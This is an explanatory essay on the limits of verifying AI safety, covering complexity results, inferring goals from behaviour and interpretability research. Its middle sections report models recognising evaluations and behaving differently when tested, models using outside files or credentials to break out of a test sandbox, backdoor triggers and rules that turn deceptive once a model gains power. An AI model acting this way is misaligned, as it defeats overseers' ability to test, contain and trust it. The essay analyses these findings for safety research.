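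Anyone with access to the system's parameters can read θ and compare it with 0.05, a check that is sound, complete and fast and requires no tests. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, but in the proof counts only the inputs on which the verifier runs the system. The example therefore shows a limit on testing, not on inspection. That limit is real, since a system can pass any finite set of tests and still behave badly on other inputs, but AI developers have the weights.

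Agarwal's experiment does use inspection, on a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units that was trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. Interval bound propagation takes a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the output. It proved that the property holds on boxes covering up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive on boxes covering 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the trilemma, but it mostly reflects how imprecise the method is. Each hidden unit corresponds to one line across the plane of possible inputs, and the 32 lines divide the plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its lowest value there is at a corner. A laptop could check every corner almost immediately to settle whether the property holds.

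The argument about computation is stronger, because this kind of exact check does not scale. A typical hidden unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network with m such units can have up to 2ᵐ patterns of units switched on and off, which for 300 units is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods avoid trying most of the patterns, but Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found. Here a solution is an input on which the network misbehaves, and running the network confirms it. A fast method for all cases of one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). If they are right,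 no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable for all networks, which is enough to establish the trilemma.

Agarwal acknowledges that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to today's language models, because they have finite precision and limited input length. Checking every input is still infeasible. A model that accepts up to 100,000 tokens (fragments of words), each from a vocabulary of 100,000, has about 10^500,000 possible full-length inputs.

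Of the three properties, completeness, the ability to recognise every safe system, is the easiest to give up. A developer only needs a verifier that recognises the system they plan to release, and they can design that system to be easy to verify. Gowal and colleagues did this in 2018, using interval bound propagation during training to produce image classifiers that the method could certify. The property they certified, that small changes to an image should not change its label, has an exact definition. "Does not deceive its users" has no such definition, and writing one may be harder than checking whether a system meets it.

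### Systems that change themselves

A safety certificate for an AI system might not hold after the system changes. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers a system that rewrites its own program using a fixed rule, Φ, which turns each version x into the next version, Φ(x). The paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next rewrite will preserve its status as safe or unsafe, provided that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and some technical conditions hold. Rice's theorem applies directly because keeping the same safety status under Φ is a property of what a program does, and some programs have it while others don't.

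Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an exhaustive search can, in principle, verify one fixed, finite system at one moment. This concession weakens the result considerably. Since Φ is itself a program, developers can run it to write the next version, then verify that version like any other fixed system before switching it on. If the new version depends on what the old one learns from live data, they can pause the system after each change and check it before restarting. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option and its drawback, that the system sits idle during the check. A company whose rivals do not pause may decide not to pause either, and then each new version acts for a while before anyone has certified it.

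Gumbau Mezquita goes too far in drawing the more sweeping conclusion that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have its safety certified for good. Suppose an agent rewrites itself every night to play better chess, but the rule for rewriting always leaves its output filter in place. One proof about the rule covers every future version, even if the agent's behaviour keeps changing. Gumbau Mezquita notes that the theorem no longer applies if developers limit the permitted changes, but counts this as a loss of generality. How much generality an AI would lose is again an engineering question.

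The paper makes a similar argument about using one AI to supervise another. A supervisor able to understand a general AI would itself be a general AI, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. But a supervisor does not always have to be as capable as the system it checks. If the AI has to attach a proof that its proposed action is safe, a small, simple program can check the proof, and people can verify that program once. The AI would then be unable to take a safe action if the proof was too long or the AI could not find one.

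### Hardness and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Researchers who look inside neural networks often search for circuits, which are small parts of a network that can produce a certain behaviour by themselves. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of this search are intractable in simple layered networks, and that accepting an approximate answer often does not help.

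*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example of why it is hard to find the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output. Six components receive two on/off signals, x₁ and x₂, and the network combines their outputs so that identical signals cancel. The result always equals x₂. The first component carries x₂, and the second and third both carry x₁. A researcher who removes one component at a time can get stuck with these three, because removing the first loses x₂ and removing either of the others leaves an x₁ with nothing to cancel it. But removing the second and third together leaves the first, which is enough on its own. To be certain of finding the smallest circuit, a researcher may have to consider every combination of components, and 1,000 components have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

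Less ambitious searches take much less computation. Adolfi and colleagues identified a weaker goal, which is to find a working circuit with at least one component it needs. For a network with 1,000 components, this takes about 10 checks, while making sure that no single component can be removed can take about a million. Hadad and colleagues used verification software to run such checks on standard vision networks, and proved that the circuits they found matched the full network across whole ranges of inputs. Circuits found by the usual sampling methods stopped matching after tiny changes to the input. But the networks were small, and each check is a verification problem of a kind that gets hard as networks grow.

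Statements about computational hardness usually depend on an unproved assumption, and one of the best known, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, failed in October 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which offers three alternatives. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis held that every method must take exponential time in the worst case, with an exponent that grows in proportion to n. OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published a separate refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), after one of its Claude models found the core algorithm without human input. Whether P equals NP remains open. The table shows how the failure of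 the hypothesis affects the results about AI.

| Result | What it assumes | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure decides halting, harm or lasting safety for all programs | Nothing | None |
| No fast verifier is exact for all neural networks | P ≠ NP | The result stands, but nobody can now infer that every exact verifier takes exponential time |
| No fast method finds the smallest circuit in every network | P ≠ NP | The same |
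| The search stays slow even when the circuit is small | FPT ≠ W[1], which is stronger than P ≠ NP | The assumption survives but has lost its main support |
| No fast verifier finds every deliberately hidden backdoor | Secure cryptography, also stronger than P ≠ NP | No direct effect |

The fourth row concerns whether any method can cope with large networks as long as the circuit is small. Trying every possible circuit is impractical, since choosing 5 components out of 10,000 gives nearly a billion billion sets to check. Adolfi and colleagues showed that for many queries no method can cope, if two classes of problem called FPT and W[1] are different. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that the two classes were different, but its failure does not show that they are the same.

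The last row comes from *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), which describes a system that misbehaves only on inputs tied to a secret key, so that finding the fault is as hard as breaking the encryption. This limits inspection as well as testing, but only for faults that somebody has hidden with great skill. Other claims in the paper are weaker. One is that safe networks make up a vanishing share (measure zero) of all possible networks. The proof assumes that, for any safe network, some tiny change to its weights would make it unsafe. That assumption fails for a network whose output stays far below the danger level on every permitted input.

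The new 3-SAT methods do not make verification easy. To use them, a verifier would first have to translate the network into a 3-SAT problem, which may be much larger than the original. If 1,000 units became a million variables, a method that takes 2^√n steps for n variables would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, no better than trying every on/off pattern of the units. Even without this growth in size, a method that takes less than exponential time can still be far too slow to run.

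*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) studies circuits like those in brains, where signals can travel in loops. It proves that finding the smallest set of neurons sufficient for a behaviour is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. That problem could remain intractable even if P equalled NP. Gumbau Mezquita uses the same class to argue that verifying even one fixed system would sometimes take exponential time. But the argument assumes only that P ≠ PSPACE, which rules out only running times that grow as a fixed power of the problem's size. Many rates of growth lie between a fixed power and an exponential, and the fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a reason to take them seriously.

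Researchers had relied on that hypothesis for a quarter of a century. Limits that depend on such assumptions are therefore less secure than Turing's or Rice's, and may not be permanent. If someone found a practical method for solving NP-complete problems, exact verification of large networks could become routine for any property people could state, though Rice's theorem would still hold for arbitrary programs.

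### The no-coincidence conjecture

Hardness proofs build a network with a difficult puzzle inside it. Training isn't designed to do that, so the networks people use may be easier to understand than the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, has tried to make this hope precise. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by the center's researcher Eric Neyman, starts from a remark by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For instance, e raised to the power π√163 is within a trillionth of a whole number, and number theorists can explain why.

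Neyman's version concerns reversible circuits, which are sequences of simple logical operations that can each be undone. (They are unrelated to the circuits inside neural networks.) Such a circuit turns 3n bits into 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and for a random circuit each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too. On average, 1,024 inputs would do this, and the probability that none would is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. If a circuit has this property, something about its structure is presumably responsible.

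According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking procedure that takes a circuit and a string of advice of manageable length. For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the procedure accept, while for 99% of random circuits no advice does. The advice serves as an explanation but not necessarily a proof, because the procedure may accept some circuits that lack the property.

An AI system that never takes a certain dangerous action, on any of an astronomical number of inputs, resembles one of these circuits. If something like the conjecture holds for neural networks, the good behaviour has a reason that people or computers could check. The conjecture does not guarantee that anyone can find that reason. Searching for it from scratch might take longer than the age of the universe, so the centre hopes to build up the explanation as the network trains.

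Disproving the conjecture would be extremely difficult because it would also prove that P ≠ NP. If P equals NP, every circuit with the property has a short proof of it, so the conjecture is true. Evidence against the conjecture is more likely to come from a specific circuit or network with a striking regularity that no one can explain despite repeated attempts.

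## Inferring an AI's goals from its behaviour

Even a perfect verifier would need an exact definition of the property it checks, and nobody has one for honesty. With other people, we usually avoid this problem by asking what they want. An employer who knows that an accountant wants to keep honest accounts doesn't have to list every kind of fraud. If developers knew an AI system's goals, they could predict its conduct in situations they had never thought of, much as the visitor in Yudkowsky's example could predict that the drive would end at the airport. But many goals can fit the same behaviour, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

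### One choice and three goals

Suppose an AI agent finds an error in its own work that the user has missed. It can report the error or hide it, and it chooses to report it. To explain this, an observer has to guess both the agent's goal and how well the agent pursues it. The scores in the table show how much each option would satisfy the agent's goal.

| Goal | Reporting | Hiding | How the agent chooses | Predicted choice |
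|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user knows about the error | +1 | −1 | Takes the option with the highest score | Report |
| The user never finds out | −1 | +1 | Takes the option with the lowest score | Report |
| None | 0 | 0 | Reports whatever the scores are | Report |

An ordinary mistake can make an agent act against its own goals, even though an agent that always does the worst thing by its own standards sounds absurd. For example, an agent that wanted to keep an error secret might report it if it wrongly believed that the user never read reports.

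If the developers later improve the agent's planning, an agent that wants the user to know about errors will keep reporting them, while one that wants secrecy will start to hide them. The developers could not have predicted which would happen from the agent's earlier behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is completely general. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the basic proof does not depend on the agent being human. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The agent's policy π, the full list of what it would do in each situation, is then

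π = p(R)

The observer knows the agent's policy π and wants to find its reward function R. But for any reward function, some planner would produce π from it, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces π. So R could be anything. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict everything the agent will do, so more observation cannot help.

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Suppose the shortest program for an agent's policy is a million bits long. Any correct pair of planner and reward function must be about that long or longer, since applying the planner to the reward function reproduces the policy. The three explanations in the table, extended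 to cover every situation, need only a few instructions beyond the policy itself ("do this and want nothing", for example). They are all among the simplest explanations, so we cannot choose between them by preferring simplicity.

Preferring the simplest explanation of an AI's behaviour also cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. Negating both the true planner and the true reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the minus signs cancel, and the program that describes them is hardly any longer.

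Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation of human behaviour is probably more complex than the trivial ones, because it must include facts about human error, such as why an irrelevant number distorts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They present this as a conjecture, and the proof that simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite doesn't depend on it.

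Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to illustrate a way around this problem. Alice holds a full house that only one of Bob's 990 possible hands can beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out the odds from the cards. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Her call fits both explanations, but the first calculation uses the cards and the second uses Bob's behaviour. Someone who could inspect her calculation might therefore be able to tell which goal she had, provided they had correctly identified what each part of it stood for.

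An AI's goals cannot be known from its behaviour alone, even in principle. People might still learn about them by combining its behaviour with other evidence, or with assumptions about what an agent is likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

### Arvan's argument

Developers are much worse off than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, because they do not know what a model would do in situations that have never come up. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues that this makes reliable alignment impossible. Arvan published the argument in the journal *AI & Society* and summarised it in January 2025 in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. It runs as follows:

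1. A language model can meet a practically unlimited range of situations, and researchers can observe only a tiny share of them. Nobody has ever observed a model that had power over humanity.
2. For any aligned rule that fits the observations, infinitely many misaligned rules fit them equally well. Arvan's example is a model that tells the truth until it gains power at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lies to achieve its goals.
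3. Interpretability does not help, since researchers collect that evidence in the same limited conditions.
4. So no research can show that a model has learned the aligned rule. Because misaligned rules are so much more numerous, Arvan adds, misalignment is always far more probable.

The claim about probability doesn't follow. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* pointed out that gravity has worked every year so far, but we would see the same thing if it were going to stop in 2027, 2028 or any later year. Having infinitely many alternatives does not make them likely. Suppose an observer gives a probability of 1/2 to a model always telling the truth, 1/4 to its switching to lies after one year, 1/8 to its switching after two years, and so on. The switching rules' probabilities add up to only 1/2. Each honest year eliminates one of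 these rules, and after five such years the probability that the model will always tell the truth is 32/33, or about 0.97.

Arvan's argument is much stronger when the switch depends on power instead of a date. Suppose the observer gives a 10% probability to the rule "tell the truth until I have power". While the model has no power, this rule and permanent honesty both predict honest answers in every test. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the conditional rule after an honest answer as

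(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1

An observer who starts by giving the conditional rule a 10% probability should still give it 10% after a billion honest answers. This is the same difficulty as in Young's hidden switch, where no amount of data from one place revealed what the observer would see in another. Arvan is right that tests of this kind cannot rule out the conditional rule, but they cannot make it more probable either. Whether the observer should start at 10% or one in a million therefore depends on what else they know.

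The LessWrong contributor thought that people could safely prefer simple explanations of gravity but not of language models, because training has complex unintended effects. One commenter compared the problem to Intel's Pentium chip, whose faulty division circuit cost the company $475 million in a 1994 recall. Nobody can test a division circuit on every input, so Intel turned to formal verification and, according to the commenter, has not had another major recall over a design error. So people can have good evidence about cases they never tried. However, Intel's engineers had designed the circuit and had an exact definition of division, while AI developers have no exact definition of honesty and did not design the mechanism that would make a model honest.

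Arvan also dismisses interpretability too quickly. A network that behaves differently once it has power must contain a mechanism that responds to signs that it has power. That mechanism is already in the weights, so developers could in principle find it before anything triggers it.

Developers can also try to trigger a conditional rule themselves. If the rule takes effect on a certain date, they can tell the model that the date has arrived. If it takes effect when the model gains power, they can stage a situation in which the model seems to have power. But a staged test is informative only if the model responds as it would in the real situation.

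### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) traces the term to Needham and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that frontier models can distinguish transcripts of tests from those of ordinary use. Sometimes a model's answer or written reasoning includes a suspicion that it is being tested. Researchers also look for signs of unstated awareness in the network's internal activity.

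Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's model voiced suspicions that it was being tested about 13% of the time, far more than earlier models. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns that were associated with fake or suspicious content and had grown stronger during training. The model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it still behaved at least as well as previous Claude models.

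A model might behave well in a test because it has a settled disposition to do so, because noticing the test serves as a reminder to be on its best behaviour, or because it is trying to fool the tester. Observing the model could not separate these explanations, but this experiment partly did. The rise in misbehaviour is evidence that awareness of being tested accounted for some of the good behaviour, and the model still did as well as its predecessors, which suggests that awareness did not account for all of it. The experiment could not distinguish a reminder from an attempt to deceive. Anthropic suspected a reminder, and acknowledged that the effect on its tests was a problem either way.

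Evaluators have already lost some evidence because models recognised that they were being tested. Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios designed to tempt models into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. The company explained in the system card (the report that accompanies a model's release) that the model had often said it was being tested and had probably been aware of this in many other cases without saying so (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

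In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 model recognised at significant rates that it was being evaluated, and did not always say so. Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, ranked it among the best models the company had tested at controlling what appears in its own reasoning, and treated this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

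For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic measured evaluation awareness without relying on the model's words. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice. By this measure, awareness affected 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema (2026), who reports these figures in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The figures are not comparable with Sonnet 4.5's 13%, which counted only awareness that the model expressed openly.

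The missing information makes a large apparent improvement harder to interpret. Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. The model could solve most of the tasks only by breaking out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The rate may have fallen because Mythos 5.2 is better behaved or because it is better at recognising tests.

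A rough calculation suggests that awareness explains little of the last drop. Assume that aware models never break out, that unaware models all do so at the same rate, and that awareness was as common in the sandbox as in the audit. Mythos 5.1 was unaware 65% of the time, so the rate for unaware models would be 21%/0.65, or about 32%. Mythos 5.2 was unaware 57% of the time, so it should have broken out in about 18% of scenarios, but it did so in only 3.1%. The weakest assumption is that awareness was equally common in both settings, since a sandbox with an obvious hole may look much more like a test than an audit does. Anthropic could check this by suppressing awareness in the sandbox and rerunning the scenarios.

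Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested can also make its behaviour hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) altered the internal activity of a small open model along the direction that separates tests from real use. This changed the model's behaviour on three tasks, and random alterations of the same size did not, which is good evidence that the direction affects behaviour. But the alteration also made the model slightly worse at reasoning, so some of the change might come from general damage.

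Telling a model that it is not being tested can work better. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model built to produce a particular marker when a prompt looked like an evaluation. A sentence saying that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, while one saying that the model was in deployment had much less effect, perhaps because developers can evaluate a deployed model too. This method may stop working if later models learn from published research that testers make this claim.

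More research can therefore reduce the uncertainty that evaluation awareness causes, but the problem is also growing. Anthropic expects the difficulty to increase as models become more capable and people use them in more settings (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### What narrows the candidates

Knowledge of how training works makes most of the rules on Arvan's infinite list very unlikely. For example, a rule that takes effect on an arbitrary future date needs extra machinery that does nothing to reduce the network's error in training, so there is no obvious reason for training to produce it. But training could still produce one of the most worrying rules on the list, "do whatever the grader will approve of", because it rewards approval directly. Where graders make mistakes, this rule can earn higher scores than honesty.

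People also infer one another's aims from behaviour, under the same logical limit, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Those assumptions work reasonably well between people, who have similar bodies and needs, but it is disputed whether they work for language models. The LessWrong dialogue *Alignment implications of LLM successes* compares a model to an intelligent alien actress who learns to speak her lines perfectly. Her performance would reveal little about what she would do if she became more intelligent. A critic answered that the comparison assumes an inner agent with goals separate from those of the characters it plays, and that nobody has found evidence of one. This is a fair objection to treating the actress as the likely case, but a good actress and a sincere speaker would say the same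 lines, so the lack of evidence in the model's behaviour cannot settle whether such an agent exists.

Evidence from inside the network might help researchers infer an AI's goals. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that attempts to find beliefs and desires in a network's internal activity are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behaviour. That seems right as a warning about labels, since a researcher who calls a pattern "intends to deceive" has to show that it affects what the model does. Internal evidence can still be useful, because researchers can check a label in situations they can create and then use it to look for trouble in situations they can't.

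### When the first failure cannot be undone

None of this proves what an AI's goals are, but for most purposes people do not need proof. If an agent that handles expense claims turns out to hide its mistakes, the company loses some money, learns that its guess about the agent's goal was wrong and replaces the agent. Probable knowledge is enough here because failures cost little and are informative.

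An irreversible failure leaves no chance to correct a wrong guess about the AI's goals. It also lowers the probability of misalignment that a sensible decision-maker would accept. If the loss would be 10,000 times the benefit, going ahead makes sense on average only if the probability of misalignment is below one in 10,000. A long record of good behaviour in low-stakes work cannot justify such a figure for a rule that takes effect only once the AI has power, as the unchanged 10% shows. The comparison with human judgement does not help much either, because people rarely rely on their reading of someone's character alone when the stakes are high. Banks, for example, require two signatures for large payments.

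Training history and internal evidence still help, because developers can collect both before anything goes wrong. They can also measure how reliable the internal evidence is by planting harmless hidden triggers in models and recording how often investigators miss them. Suppose again that the starting probability of a dangerous trigger is 10%, and that investigators search the network and find nothing. If they miss 1% of triggers and never raise false alarms, the probability falls to about one in 900. To get it below one in 10,000, investigators would have to miss fewer than one in 1,100 triggers. To show that with 95% confidence, they would have to find about 3,300 planted triggers in a row without a miss, and the planted triggers would have to be as hard to find as real ones.

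## Looking inside the network

Whether investigators could find 3,300 planted triggers in a row depends on how well they can read a neural network. Interpretability is also the best available test of whether AI's opacity is temporary, because researchers can already take all the measurements they want, so a lack of data wouldn't be the reason if they never managed to explain a frontier model. They can even rerun any calculation with one part changed, which no biologist can do with a brain.

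### The cat and car neuron

Each layer of a neural network contains many neurons, units that combine the numbers they receive into a single output called an activation. A neuron fires when its activation is large. To find out what a neuron does, researchers can show the network thousands of images or texts and see which ones make that neuron fire.

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues looked inside InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image-recognition network. Some neurons in the early layers clearly detected curves, but one deeper neuron fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it seems to respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls that almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

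The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by packing unrelated ones into the same neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts, each as a different combination of the two activations. The five combinations can be drawn as directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. The network's reading for a concept is how far the current activations point in that concept's direction. When only "dog" is present, its reading is 1, while its two neighbours read 0.31 and the remaining two read −0.81, so the network correctly identifies "dog".

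Now suppose that "dog" and "heart" are both present and "apple" lies between them on the circle. The readings for "dog" and "heart" fall to 0.19 each and the reading for "apple" rises to 0.62, so the network wrongly detects an apple. This mistake does little harm if the two concepts rarely occur together. If each appears in one input in a thousand, independently of the other, both appear in only one in a million. A network with too few neurons therefore works best if it combines unrelated concepts. If networks do this, knowing one of the concepts a neuron represents doesn't help you guess the others.

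Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is only one possible cause of it. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three others. In the simplest, the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own, but it spreads each concept across several. Suppose "dog" sets two neurons to (1, 1) and "car" sets them to (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the concepts don't interfere, because adding the two activations detects only dogs and subtracting the second from the first detects only cars.

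### Automatic labels and sparse autoencoders

Early results on language models looked even worse. In 2023 Cammarata, then at OpenAI, started a project that used GPT-4 to label the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages marked with the neuron's activation on each word and described what made it fire. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. By the most generous measure, the descriptions predicted activations well for about 1.7% of the neurons. The same year, as Cammarata recounts, Anthropic had neurons in a small one-layer language model rated for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

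If superposition is the problem, researchers have to undo it before they can read anything. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that they train on the activations of the first. Its input, x, is the list of activations in one part of the model as it processes one word, perhaps 4,000 numbers. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list, f, of perhaps 64,000 numbers, and then tries to rebuild x from f. Training minimises

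‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt version. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, the second penalises every entry of f that is not zero, and λ sets the balance between them. The result is a short list of active "features" for each word, perhaps 50 out of the 64,000. People or other AI models then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

Many of the features made sense. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used the method to split some of that network's mixed neurons into cleaner parts. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reported in March 2025 that Anthropic's researchers had found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and that when they boosted it, Claude brought up the bridge whatever it was asked. By then they could also trace how features worked together. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model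 activated "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before writing any of the next line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of that line.

The most serious disappointment was how much the autoencoders left out. A researcher can measure this by replacing the model's activations with the rebuilt ones and letting the model continue. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The damage had looked small in papers because they reported it as a change in average prediction error. But as a model improves, each further reduction in error takes far more computation, so the same increase in error matters much more for a good model than for a poor one.

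Different teams' autoencoders also produced different maps of the same AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a history of these methods. Even a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, can yield features that score well on the usual measures. For some practical jobs, a much simpler tool called a linear probe worked better. To build a basic probe for cats, a researcher averages a model's activations over many texts about cats, then checks how closely new activations match that average. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that linear probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests.

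### Several explanations for one network

Even with better tools, researchers might not be able to tell which explanation of a network is correct. Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions, searched exhaustively for explanations that met the field's usual standards, and found many for the same network. Different parts of the network could each reproduce the behaviour of the whole, and a single part could fit several algorithms.

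A network that answers "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on could use different algorithms. It might check that at least one switch is on and that they are not both on. Or it might check whether the first is on without the second, and then whether the second is on without the first. Both algorithms give the right answer in all four cases. If the network has spare neurons, researchers may find activity that matches both algorithms, and the question of which one the network "really" uses may then have no answer.

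This is the same kind of underdetermination that Armstrong and Mindermann proved for goals, and here it remains even with access to the weights. Either explanation is enough to predict when the network will answer "yes", because the two agree on every input. But nobody can check every input to a language model, so two explanations that fit all the tests may disagree on untested inputs, and then it matters a great deal which one is right.

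### Pragmatic interpretability

In April 2025, Amodei bet that interpretability would become reliable between 2030 and 2035. That same month, Anthropic joined a $50 million investment in Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) quotes Amodei calling research into networks' mechanisms "among the best bets" for making them understandable and steerable.

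Google DeepMind's team became less ambitious over the same year. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks. It would instead work directly on safety problems where its skills gave it an advantage, and judge its methods by whether they worked on tasks with measurable results. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, cited Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested as an influential example. Researchers learned something important about the model from that experiment without a general explanation of how the model worked.

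### The case that networks are already clean

Ten months later, Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its best evidence. Cammarata looked again at the images that activated the cat and car neuron and, after a few seconds, saw that they shared a V shape. The neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that respond to a shape or pose shared by different objects.

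People can find something in common between almost any two pictures, so the images that fail to activate the neuron are better evidence of what it detects. The dobermann fails to activate it, which fits "V shape" but not "animal faces and cars". However, Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. This neuron's activation alone still doesn't show whether the network has been shown a cat.

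*Zoom In* also described a car detector whose output seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing information about the car there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron retrieves it, and knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

The strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1 with several architectural improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep networks learn. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same. In the last layer, where almost nothing had made sense before, 99–100% of the neurons became easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition had made the original neurons hard to interpret, the smallest networks should have mixed unrelated concepts the most. Instead, their concepts became coarser, with one neuron for cars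 in general where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This is good evidence against superposition in InceptionV1, but that network is tiny and only classifies images.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated things. In a frontier model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded to "pr", some Bengali text and apparently random strings in web addresses. When decoded, the strings contained more "pr" words, according to the essay as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

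Neurons in many recent language models can have negative as well as positive activations, so Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

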